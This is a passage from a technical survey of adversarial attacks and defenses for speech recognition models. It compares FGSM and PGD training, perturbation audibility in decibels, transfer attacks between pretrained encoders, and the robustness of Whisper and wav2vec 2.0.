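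where H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss surface curves. FGSM finds the best δ for the linear term and ignores the curvature. Shrinking δ by a factor of 50, from 0.002 to 0.00004, shrinks the linear term by 50 and the curvature term by 2,500. With a small enough budget, the loss is almost a straight slope, and PGD's extra steps end up in nearly the same place as FGSM's single one.

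The small perturbation budget can't be the whole explanation, because the undefended recognizer had a WER of 48.7% under FGSM and 75.6% under PGD-100 with the same budget. Its loss surface must have been strongly curved even within that budget. The FGSM-trained model had WERs of 40.2% under FGSM and 40.5% under PGD-100, so training had apparently flattened the surface there. The step size may also have helped. If Huq and colleagues used ε/4 for FGSM training too, their model was trained on weaker attacks than standard FGSM, which takes a full step of ε.

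FGSM training of image classifiers breaks down as the perturbation budget ε grows, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a classifier of small color photographs during FGSM training with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell abruptly from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss surface had become sharply curved near the training images, so a full FGSM step no longer found the harmful perturbations and the model stopped learning to resist them. Starting FGSM from a random point helped up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero.

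The closest evidence in audio comes from speaker recognition. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.002, which is 50 times the mixPGD budget. The strong attack is PGD-40 in Pal et al. and PGD-100 in Jati et al.

| Study | Training | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under strong PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | FGSM | 57.0% | 9.6% |
| Pal and colleagues | PGD-10 | 88.8% | 75.6% |
| Jati and colleagues | FGSM | 20% | 0% |
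| Jati and colleagues | PGD-10 | 73% | 43% |

FGSM training gave little or no protection against PGD in either study. This differs somewhat from catastrophic overfitting on images, because accuracy under FGSM was also low. A model that identifies one of 251 speakers may also behave differently from one that transcribes sentences. Still, the near-tie in the mixPGD experiments is poor evidence for using FGSM training at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found two remedies for catastrophic overfitting on images, a smaller FGSM step and a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way throughout the allowed region. The penalty let FGSM training work at larger budgets and brought its results close to those of PGD training.

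Kürzinger and colleagues trained with a random ε, which may have protected their models in a similar way, because most of the perturbations were well below the maximum. However, they tested the models only with single-step attacks, and a recognizer that had overfitted to FGSM could look robust on such a test while failing completely under PGD.

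## How much robustness survives at realistic perturbation sizes

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can only use perturbations that listeners miss or ignore, so a defense matters most at those sizes. Published limits on perturbation size range from 0.00004 in the mixPGD experiments to 0.2, and some studies use decibels instead. Comparing them requires a common scale and some knowledge of what people can hear.

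### Converting ε to decibels

The SNR of a perturbation depends on how loud the speech is. Engineers usually measure loudness by root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, the square root of the average squared sample. A perturbation that changes every sample by exactly +ε or −ε has an RMS amplitude of ε, so

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( RMS(x) / ε )

For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 on a scale of −1 to 1, ε = 0.001 gives a signal-to-noise amplitude ratio of 50, or an SNR of 34 decibels. Making ε ten times larger lowers the SNR by 20 decibels.

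| ε | Change per sample on the 16-bit scale | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | 54 dB |
| 0.001 | 33 | 34 dB |
| 0.0016 | 52 | 30 dB |
| 0.0022 | 72 | 27 dB |
| 0.01 | 328 | 14 dB |
| 0.1 | 3,277 | −6 dB |

In the last row, the perturbation has four times the power of the speech.

The 27 and 30 decibel rows match the budgets in two studies from October 2026, one by Nafez and colleagues and the other titled *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*. Nafez and colleagues calculate ε for each recording from its average power, so quieter recordings get smaller perturbations. With a fixed ε, a recording with half the amplitude of the one in the example has an SNR 6 decibels lower.

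An RMS amplitude of 0.05 is reasonable for LibriSpeech, which most of these studies use. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, added Gaussian noise to its recordings and reported SNRs of 10 to 14 decibels for the weaker noise and 7 to 11 for the stronger. If the standard deviations were 0.01 and 0.02, the speech had RMS amplitudes between about 0.03 and 0.07. (Their description of the experiment gives 0.1 and 0.2, but their tables use the smaller values, and the larger ones would imply implausibly loud speech.)

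The formula describes the loudest perturbation that ε permits, but actual perturbations can be much quieter. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), PGD perturbations on the same corpus had an average SNR of 38 decibels at ε = 0.005 and 49 decibels at ε = 0.0015, while the formula gives 20 and 30 decibels. If the speech was about as loud as in the example, the typical perturbation was an eighth of the permitted size.

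An attack limited only by SNR can concentrate its power in a few places, making its largest change bigger than the ε the formula gives. The perturbations in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) had an SNR of 20 decibels, which an evenly spread perturbation would reach at ε = 0.005. On LibriSpeech, their largest change to any sample averaged 0.034, nearly seven times as much. Training with ε = 0.005 would never expose a model to such peaks, even though the SNR is the same.

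### What listeners notice

Olivier and Raj give a rule of thumb that people typically find noise hard to perceive when the SNR is above 20 to 25 decibels. By that rule, perturbations at ε = 0.001 would be hard to perceive, but those at 0.01 would not. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defenses that transform incoming audio, similarly calls a limit of 500 on the 16-bit scale "fairly perceptible". That limit is an ε of about 0.015, or 10 decibels.

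Listening tests suggest the rule is too simple. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked 25 people whether individual clips were clean. They compared a standard attack with one that used auditory masking to hide the perturbation under the speech.

| Clip | Average SNR | Judged clean | Judged identical to the original |
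|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 82% | 90% |
| Standard attack | 23 dB | 14% | 0% |
| Masked attack | 7 dB | 36% | 44% |

Relative to the speech, the masked perturbations had almost 40 times the power of the standard ones, yet more people took them for clean audio. Most people also noticed the standard attack at 23 decibels, a level that is borderline by the rule of thumb. The participants were friends and colleagues of the researchers and knew they were listening for unusual noise or manipulation, so ordinary listeners would probably notice less.

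Qin and colleagues had found the same pattern with 80 listeners recruited online. When listeners were asked whether a single clip contained background noise, they said yes for 19% of clean clips, 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method, and 23% of clips made with masking. Carlini and Wagner's method keeps the largest change to any sample small, but this evidently does not make the perturbation inaudible.

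Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, made the masking constraint stricter by lowering the thresholds a further 12 decibels. Audio experts generally could not tell the attacked clips from clean ones, but the attacks still made four speech denoisers (programs that remove background noise) output unintelligible audio.

Ordinary PGD does not account for masking. It can change samples as much during a pause, when no speech covers the noise, as during a loud vowel. At ε = 0.0001, a listener would almost certainly not hear the noise. At 0.001, a casual listener would probably miss it, but someone comparing the clip with the original might notice it. At 0.01, it is plainly audible unless the attacker shapes it to fit under the speech. These are estimates, because none of these listening tests used plain PGD noise at exactly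 those levels.

Some attacks can succeed even if people hear the perturbation. Olivier and Raj (2022) give the example of a platform that uses speech recognition to find hateful content in uploads. People who want to hear such a recording may not mind some hiss, and a moderator may blame the hiss on a poor microphone. For this kind of attack, ε = 0.01 is a realistic perturbation size.

An attacker rarely needs that large a perturbation against an undefended recognizer. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper models of every size with 200 steps of PGD at an SNR of 40 decibels (an ε of about 0.0005). WER rose from 1.6% to 34.1% on the largest model and from 5.8% to 96.1% on the smallest multilingual one. A useful defense therefore has to work at 30 to 40 decibels, and preferably at 14 as well.

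### A recognizer fine-tuned on PGD examples

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) tested one hybrid recognizer at perturbation budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2. Its Conformer, a Transformer with added convolutional layers, estimates how likely each speech sound is in each frame, and a separate search turns these estimates into words. The researchers made the whole calculation differentiable back to the audio samples.

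Joshi and colleagues report that full adversarial training of speech recognizers has trouble converging. They therefore began with a model trained normally on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and fine-tuned it on PGD-7 examples at one-tenth of the original learning rate. They chose each perturbation to increase the loss on the correct transcript.

Training used values of ε drawn from a log-uniform distribution between 0.0001 and 0.02, which makes every decibel level from 54 down to 8 equally likely. Half of these values were therefore below about 0.0014 and only 13% were above 0.01, so training included many barely audible perturbations and relatively few loud ones.

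The tests used the first 100 utterances of LibriSpeech's clean test set, since long attacks are slow to compute. Each attack was adaptive and was designed to make the model output a chosen phrase about as long as the correct transcript.

The fine-tuned model also had a second defense, random smoothing, which adds weak Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.001) to every incoming recording. The table shows WER against what the speaker actually said.

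| Attack | ε | No defense | Random smoothing only | Adversarial fine-tuning and random smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.001 | 7.2% | 10.4% | 5.7% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 11.6% | 13.1% | 20.5% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 74.8% | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| PGD-7 | 0.0001 | 6.4% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| PGD-7 | 0.001 | 25.9% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| PGD-7 | 0.01 | 63.6% | 65.7% | 40.4% |
| PGD-7 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% |
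| PGD-500 | 0.01 | 97.8% | 101.4% | 68.8% |
| PGD-500 | 0.1 | 100.6% | 101.2% | 102.0% |

At ε = 0.001, the defended model did almost as well under a seven-step PGD attack as on clean speech, where its WER was just under 5%. At ε = 0.01, it got two words in five wrong after seven steps and more than two in three after 500. At ε = 0.1, the defense made no real difference.

Small differences in the table mean little. A hundred LibriSpeech utterances contain roughly 2,000 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about two words. Random smoothing also makes results vary from run to run. The same defended model had a clean WER of 4.7% in one set of tests and 5.0% in another.

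#### How much of the gain came from random smoothing

Random smoothing accounts for much of the robustness gain at ε = 0.001. By itself, it cut WER under PGD-7 from 25.9% to 10.5%, and adding fine-tuning lowered it to 5.9%. The study has no fine-tuned model without smoothing, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

At ε = 0.01, smoothing alone had no useful effect, so the drop from 65.7% to 40.4% must come from fine-tuning or from combining the two. Smoothing alone probably failed because the noise was too weak. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the noise has about the same power as a perturbation with ε = 0.001, but only a hundredth of the power of one with ε = 0.01.

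Random noise can also help without any adversarial examples. Żelasko and colleagues trained their Transformer on speech with added Gaussian noise and also added noise at test time. At ε = 0.01, WER fell from 65.3% to 16.4% under FGSM and from 22.6% to 15.9% under PGD-7. These WERs are lower than the Conformer's 20.5% and 40.4%, but noise is not necessarily the better defense. PGD-7 did far less damage to the undefended Transformer than to the undefended Conformer, partly because the Transformer was trained with label smoothing.

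An attacker can partly counter random smoothing by averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of a recording. Olivier and Raj averaged over 16 copies in their tests of smoothing. Joshi and colleagues describe computing gradients through the defense but do not mention averaging, so their attacks may have been somewhat weaker than an adaptive attack could be.

#### Why FGSM did more damage to the defended model

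At ε = 0.01, FGSM raised the defended model's WER to 20.5% and the undefended model's to 11.6%. But the undefended model wasn't robust, since PGD-7 with the same budget raised its WER to 63.6%. Its loss surface is probably too curved for FGSM's single large step to work well, and fine-tuning may have flattened that surface in the defended model.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Joshi and colleagues also put a separately trained denoiser in front of the recognizer, combined it with random smoothing, and got nearly the same results at ε = 0.01 (21.7% under FGSM and 40.6% under PGD-7). This defense left the recognizer's weights unchanged, so flattening the recognizer's loss surface cannot account for those results.

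An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the fair comparison is between each model's worst results. By that measure, fine-tuning did help at 0.01, because PGD-7 was the stronger of the two attacks on both models.

#### Blocking a chosen phrase

Fine-tuning was better at stopping the attacker's phrase than at preserving the speaker's words. Under PGD-500 with ε = 0.01, the undefended model's target WER, measured against the attacker's phrase, was 40.7%, so it output more than half of the attacker's words correctly. Fine-tuning raised target WER to 91.1%, but WER against the correct transcript was 68.8%, so most of the speaker's words were still lost.

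At ε = 0.1, the result reversed. Target WER was 16.5% for the undefended model and 10.0% for the one fine-tuned to resist attacks, so the fine-tuned model transcribed the attacker's phrase slightly more accurately.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports a similar benefit against targeted attacks. Its attack succeeded only 30% of the time on a small recognizer adversarially trained with ε = 0.002, but the recognizer's WER on clean speech nearly doubled. The recognizer was built with Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, and trained on five hours of speech. Training with a larger ε blocked more of the attacks but reduced accuracy further.

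Joshi and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning the denoiser and the recognizer as one system, with attacks computed through both. When they updated only the denoiser's weights, WER at ε = 0.01 was 10.3% under PGD-7 and 25.4% under PGD-500.

### Longer attacks

Going from seven PGD steps to 500 raised the fine-tuned Conformer's WER at ε = 0.01 from 40.4% to 68.8%. It also changed the ranking of the defenses. Adversarial fine-tuning and the separately trained denoiser were practically tied under PGD-7, but under PGD-500 WER was 94.1% with the denoiser, compared with 68.8% with fine-tuning.

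Extra steps have mattered less in other studies. When Jati and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained speaker recognizer at ε = 0.002, its accuracy fell from about 48% under PGD-10 to 43% under PGD-100, with most of the loss between 10 and 20 steps. They suggest that 20 to 30 steps may be enough to push a perturbation to the edge of the permitted range, after which more steps add little. Pal and colleagues also found that PGD-trained speaker recognizers held fairly steady from 10 steps to 100. In the mixPGD experiments, which used a far smaller perturbation budget, going from 20 steps to 100 hardly changed the best model's WER.

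Several differences could explain why the Conformer lost so much more. Its perturbation budget was five times as large as the one in the speaker studies, which gives an attack more room to search, and its comparison started from seven attack steps rather than ten. The task was also harder for the attacker, who had to change many words at once to produce a whole target sentence, whereas a speaker recognizer outputs a single label. Under FGSM and PGD-7, target WER on the Conformer never fell below 90%, so these short attacks were clearly stopping before they could produce the target sentences.

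This matters most for the encouraging WER of 5.9% at ε = 0.001, a perturbation that a listener is likely to miss, because that figure comes from a seven-step attack. Joshi and colleagues ran the 500-step attack only at 0.01 and 0.1. The seven-step attack also aimed at a particular phrase and damaged the correct transcript only as a side effect.

An attacker who only wants to ruin a transcript can do much more damage at that level. Olivier and Raj (2022) tested an undefended Transformer recognizer, also trained on LibriSpeech, with 200 steps of untargeted PGD at 35 decibels. Its WER rose from 2.4% to 75.9%. The undefended Conformer, at almost the same SNR, reached only 25.9% under the seven-step targeted attack. The recognizers and the way the attacks limit the perturbation differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that PGD-7 was a mild test. The published figures don't show whether the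 fine-tuned Conformer would hold up well against a long untargeted attack at 0.001.

### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for the perturbations that its inner search can produce. Żelasko and colleagues warned in 2021 that it can fail against types of attack not used in training, and gave this as a reason to study preprocessing defenses instead.

#### Larger perturbations

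The simplest way for an attack to fall outside what a model was trained on is to use a larger ε. Pal and colleagues trained their speaker recognizers at ε = 0.002 and tested them at values from 0.001 to 0.01. Accuracy under PGD-100 fell as ε grew for every defense they tried.

For the Conformer, the defense had no effect at 0.1, which was five times the largest training budget. This failure has limited practical importance because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, such perturbations are very easy to hear and Gaussian noise of the same strength would also badly damage recognition. The result at 0.01 is more worrying, because that budget was inside the trained range and the defended model still lost most of the transcript under a long attack.

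#### Perturbations of another kind

An attacker can also alter audio in ways that a limit on changes to the audio samples does not describe. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026), Liao and colleagues tested four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, which has 244 million parameters. One version used the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other three used variations on the training method.

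The researchers transferred all the attacks on English speech: they built them on the original, undefended Whisper-small, then ran the same audio through the defended versions. The table shows WER on LibriSpeech.

| Attack | Original Whisper-small | Four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% |
| PGD with momentum and variance tuning | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
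| Fixed sound added before the speech | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% |
| Changes in a speech-feature space | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

Adversarial training appears to work very well against plain PGD. In a test with 50 steps and a loud perturbation (ε = 0.02, about 8 decibels), the defended models made only a few more errors than they did on clean speech.

Part of that success probably comes from how the models were tested, since the original model faced a white-box attack and the defended models faced only a transferred one. The study did not include a white-box attack on the defended models, or a version of Whisper-small fine-tuned on ordinary speech, which would have shown how much any retraining weakens these perturbations. Nafez and colleagues argue that resisting perturbations built on a public model is a narrower goal than white-box robustness.

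The results with momentum also indicate that the defended models were more vulnerable to waveform perturbations than the plain PGD figures suggest. Momentum carries information from earlier gradients into each new step, and variance tuning also uses gradients at nearby points. Both make a perturbation less specific to the model the attacker built it on. Adding variance tuning to the momentum attack raised WER by only about one point on the original Whisper-small, but roughly doubled it on the defended versions.

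The fixed sound is a short noise that makes Whisper transcribe nothing when played before any recording. It stopped working on all four defended models, but a low-pass filter also reduced WER to 7.5% on the undefended model. Because the attack is so easy to defeat, the defended models' resistance to it is little evidence of how well adversarial training generalizes.

Adversarial training helped much less against the speech-feature attack, which resynthesizes the audio from an altered representation of the speech. It lowered WER by only 4 to 8 points. On Mandarin, it reduced the character error rate under PGD from 69.0% to between 14.9% and 17.4%, but under the feature attack only from 72.3% to about 66%.

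Resynthesis alone does not explain these errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the procedure designed to cause mistakes, the resynthesized speech had a WER of 6.6%, close to the clean figure. The attack also worked when the speech was played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones. In a test with 100 utterances, WER was 78.2% for attacked speech and 7.5% for clean speech played and recorded the same way.

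People mostly did not notice the changes. Ten volunteers compared pairs of clean and attacked clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard attacked clips alone, they found no significant distortion in 92% of them. Their transcripts of the attacked speech had a WER of 5.5%. The study is small, but its results are far better for the attacker than those of the standard attacks that Ettenhofer and colleagues tested.

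Automatic quality scores matched the volunteers' judgments. UTMOS, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech from 1 to 5, gave clean speech 3.76, the feature attack 3.59 and plain PGD 3.31. The feature attack, which adversarial training hardly affected, was therefore less noisy and sounded closer to normal speech than plain PGD, which adversarial training handled best.

Preprocessing the audio did not solve the problem either. Liao and colleagues tried four such defenses on the original Whisper-small, and WER under the feature attack still ranged from 57.0%, with the method in *WaveGuard*, to 78.6%.

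The study does not state the ε used to train the defended models, so it is unclear how far the PGD tests exceeded that value. Training with a larger ε would probably help little against the feature attack, which has no ε limit on the audio samples. Including feature-space changes in the inner search would address the weakness more directly. Liao and colleagues recommend extending adversarial training beyond waveform perturbations, but they did not train a model that way.

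## Robustness from self-supervised pretraining alone

Many speech recognizers now start from a model pretrained on thousands of hours of unlabeled speech. This pretraining makes them far more robust to ordinary background noise, but it does not replace adversarial training. A white-box attacker can still ruin their output with a faint perturbation, and pretraining makes a targeted attack built for one recognizer more likely to work on another.

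### How the models learn from unlabeled speech

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT use nearly the same network. Learned filters turn the audio into a series of vectors, and a Transformer relates each one to the rest of the recording. During pretraining, the training program masks (hides) stretches of these vectors, and the Transformer has to predict the hidden content from the speech around it.

For wav2vec 2.0, the prediction is a multiple-choice question. At each masked position t, the Transformer outputs a vector cₜ, which should resemble the true vector qₜ more than it resembles a set of distractors taken from elsewhere in the recording:

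loss = −log [ exp( sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ ) / Σ (over qₜ and the distractors q) exp( sim(cₜ, q)/κ ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, and κ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates right from wrong answers. The candidate vectors are quantized, meaning the model rounds each one to an entry in a learned codebook.

HuBERT instead learns to predict a cluster label for each masked frame. A clustering algorithm first groups the frames by their acoustic features. Later rounds cluster the network's own features, which gives better groups. WavLM, a newer related model, adds a denoising task. After pretraining, developers add an output layer to each of the three models and fine-tune on transcribed speech, usually with the CTC loss.

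Self-supervised pretraining might help against attacks for two reasons. A network that can fill in missing speech from context might also override a corrupted stretch, and a codebook entry or group label usually stays the same when the sound changes very slightly.

Masking differs from an attack because the training program replaces masked vectors with a special marker, so the network can identify the missing parts and rely on the rest. An attacker slightly changes every part of the recording without marking the changes. Neither loss penalizes the network when a tiny change in the audio causes a large change in its output, which is the weakness that the inner search of adversarial training looks for.

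### Attacks on the shared encoder

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, ran the first test of this kind. They used SUPERB, a benchmark in which one frozen pretrained model serves many speech tasks, each with its own small output network. Their attacker has the pretrained model but knows nothing about the task, so the attack simply pushes the model's representation z, averaged over its layers, as far as possible from where it was:

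maximize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖ z(x + δ) − z(x) ‖₂

The table shows two of the nine tasks. The clean scores are perfect, so the 100 test clips were evidently ones the models already handled correctly.

| Perturbation | wav2vec 2.0: WER | wav2vec 2.0: keyword accuracy | HuBERT: WER | HuBERT: keyword accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Random noise of similar strength | 0.5% | 98.7% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
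| Built on the other model | 5.5% | 91.0% | 1.9% | 96.7% |
| Built on the model itself | 19.2% | 65.7% | 26.8% | 64.3% |

Random noise had little effect on either model, but perturbations of about the same strength had a large effect when the attacker had the model's gradients. On wav2vec 2.0, random noise moved the representation by 30% of its length, a perturbation crafted using HuBERT moved it by 58%, and one crafted using wav2vec 2.0 itself moved it by 81%.

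Listeners found the perturbations hard to hear. Five people each heard 36 pairs of clips and chose which clip in each pair matched a reference. They were right 58.9% of the time (106 of 180). Guessing would give about 90 correct answers, so they probably heard a difference sometimes. The study reports a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.7 without a unit, which makes its results hard to compare with those at known decibel levels. It also includes no model without pretraining, so it shows that pretrained models are vulnerable but not whether pretraining made them more or less so.

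### Pretrained recognizers beside recognizers trained from scratch

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked wav2vec 2.0 and four recognizers without pretraining, two of them Transformers and two LSTMs (a type of recurrent network). All the models in the table learned from the same 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech audio.

The targeted attack was Carlini and Wagner's. The genetic attack is untargeted and uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps the ones that most degrade the model's performance, and recombines them. Its perturbations had an average SNR of 20 decibels.

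| Recognizer | Pretrained | Clean WER | Targeted success | SNR of targeted attack | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | No | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM with CTC | No | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer with attention | No | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer with CTC | No | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Yes | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
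| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Yes | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

The targeted attack succeeded on every clip for both wav2vec 2.0 models, while attacks on the LSTMs sometimes failed and needed much louder perturbations. This weakness cannot be attributed to pretraining, because the Transformers trained from scratch were just as easy to fool. The pretrained models were slightly more robust than the CTC Transformer, requiring 5 to 8 decibels more noise to fool. That is roughly twice the amplitude, but the noise was still very quiet.

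Pretraining appears more effective against the genetic attack, which added 8 to 13 percentage points to the WER of the two wav2vec 2.0 models in the table and 15 to 20 points to that of the others. The attack searches without gradients, so its perturbations are closer to random noise, which pretrained models tolerate well. A developer who tested only with weak attacks could easily mistake this tolerance for robustness to stronger ones.

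### Targeted attacks that transfer

Before 2022, a perturbation built to make one speech recognizer output a chosen sentence rarely worked on another. Researchers had found almost no transfer even between DeepSpeech 2 models that differed only in their random initialization. A company that kept its model's weights secret therefore had some protection against targeted attacks.

Olivier and Raj found an exception among wav2vec 2.0 models. They built perturbations on one fine-tuned copy of the Base model and tested them on another. Target WER was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other, so the attacked copy output roughly half of the attacker's words. Untargeted PGD at 25 decibels transferred even better, raising WER against the correct transcript to between 80% and 84%.

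Olivier and Raj also attacked the public pretrained encoder without labels, much as Wu and colleagues had done. This attack did not require a fine-tuned copy of the recognizer. At 30 decibels, WER rose from 3.5% to 48.8% on the Base recognizer fine-tuned with 960 hours of speech, and from 6.3% to 28.6% on one fine-tuned with 100 hours. The Large model, which has different weights, was almost unaffected, with a WER of 3.4%.

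In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) then designed an attack specifically for transfer. They gave each of 85 LibriSpeech clips an unrelated target sentence of similar length. The attack lowered the combined loss of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, over 10,000 steps. To avoid perturbations that worked only on those two, they kept the version that did best on a third model, Data2Vec Base. They also left dropout active in the surrogates so that the attack could not rely on any particular set of connections.

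The table shows results at 30 decibels on models that the attack never used. Target success is 100% minus target WER.

| Model under attack | Unlabeled pretraining data | Target success | WER, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light, VoxPopuli and GigaSpeech | 21.7% | 100% |
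| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |

Pretrained models output much of the attacker's sentence, especially if their pretraining data came from the same audiobooks as the surrogates' data. Models without pretraining output almost none of it, but their transcripts were still unusable, with WERs of 63% to 91%.

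#### The same network with and without pretraining

These models differ in more than pretraining, so Olivier, Abdullah and Raj also trained wav2vec 2.0 networks from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed speech. These were mediocre recognizers, with clean WERs of 9.1% for Large and 11.3% for Base. For a fairer comparison, the researchers included a pretrained Base model fine-tuned on only 10 hours of speech, which had almost the same clean WER as the Base model trained from scratch.

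The next table compares these two. The scores measure matching characters instead of words. Even unrelated sentences match on 15% to 20% of characters, so scores below about 20% count as failures.

| Model used to build the attack | Pretrained Base (clean WER 11.1%) | Base from scratch (clean WER 11.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model under attack (white-box) | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Large, pretrained on LibriSpeech | 43.1% | 11.2% |
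| Large, pretrained on Libri-Light | 42.7% | 7.2% |
| Large, from scratch | 3.5% | 19.1% |

Self-supervised pretraining made no useful difference to robustness against white-box attacks. It made the model more vulnerable to transferred attacks, but only when the attacker's surrogate model was also pretrained. The two Base models are equally accurate on clean speech, so accuracy can't explain the difference in their vulnerability.

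Pretraining looks better in one white-box result, where the attack scored 67.0% on a Large model pretrained on LibriSpeech and 99.9% on one trained from scratch. But the attack scored 97.1% on another Large model pretrained on more unlabeled speech. The attacks also ran for only 1,000 steps with dropout on, which slows white-box attacks, so the 67.0% may be low partly because the search hadn't finished.

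This is the closest thing to a controlled test of pretraining, but it covers only targeted attacks. No published study appears to compare the same recognizer with and without pretraining under a long, untargeted white-box attack, so it remains unclear whether pretraining reduces the damage from such an attack.

#### Why pretraining might help the attacker

Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on the same features of the audio. A recognizer needs only some of the information in speech to transcribe it. High and low frequencies carry overlapping clues, for example, so two networks trained from scratch can learn to use different ones. Predicting hidden audio requires a much fuller description of the sound, so pretrained networks can differ less in what they learn. A perturbation that exploits a feature in one pretrained model is therefore more likely to exploit the same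 feature in another.

On this account, attacks with exact targets should transfer worst, because producing a whole sentence requires many features to match. The researchers tested this with five small Conformers trained from scratch on LibriSpeech. An attack that tried only to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript transferred 18% of the time on average. They saw the same pattern in image classifiers. Attacks that had to control only the top label transferred more than 30% of the time, but when they had to set the order of several labels, the rate fell toward the 10% expected by chance.

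Both experiments support the claim about exact targets. Neither measures whether pretraining makes features overlap, so that part remains a hypothesis.

Transfer between pretrained models also depends heavily on the attack. *Hearing the Unspoken* (June 2026) trains a generator network to produce the perturbations. A generator trained against wav2vec 2.0 gave HuBERT an average WER of only 11.3%, and one trained against HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 a WER of 8.4%. The transcripts would have contained noticeable errors but stayed readable.

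### Natural noise, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks

Speech papers use "robust" to describe models that cope with background noise, models that still transcribe speech correctly under attack, and models that do not output an attacker's chosen phrase. A recognizer can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

The clearest comparison comes from Olivier and Raj's tests of Whisper. OpenAI trained Whisper on transcribed speech, not by masked prediction, but the question is similar because its huge, varied training set also made it unusually tolerant of noise. In the table, the white noise is as loud as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels), and the untargeted attack is 200-step PGD at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels.

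| Recognizer | Clean WER | WER in white noise | WER under untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on LibriSpeech | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 82.4% |

Whisper small handled noise far better than the LibriSpeech Transformer but did no better under the untargeted attack. It did better than the Transformer against targeted attacks, though those figures come from only 17 clips. Whisper large was the most accurate of the three models under the untargeted attack, but the targeted attack succeeded more often against it than against Whisper small.

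wav2vec 2.0 shows a similar split. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, found that noisy recordings raised its WER only from 3.1% to 5.4%, while the WER of a Transformer rose from 9.9% to 19.9%. Carlini and Wagner's attack nevertheless succeeded on all 300 clips for both models.

*Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajendran and Zou, 2022) may partly explain why random noise does so little harm. Rajendran and Zou passed clean and noisy versions of the same speech through wav2vec 2.0 and compared the activations. The difference shrank from layer to layer, except at layer 11, as if the network were gradually removing the noise. They also found HuBERT more tolerant of noise than wav2vec 2.0, but they compared a Large HuBERT with a Base wav2vec 2.0, so size may be the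 reason.

Benchmarks that average over many conditions can hide these differences. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested recognizers in 114 scenarios, including room echo, accents, special effects and PGD attacks. Whisper was the most robust on average, and larger models tended to beat smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had much more training data. That ranking is useful for choosing a recognizer for noisy rooms, but an average is a poor guide to how a model would fare against an attacker.

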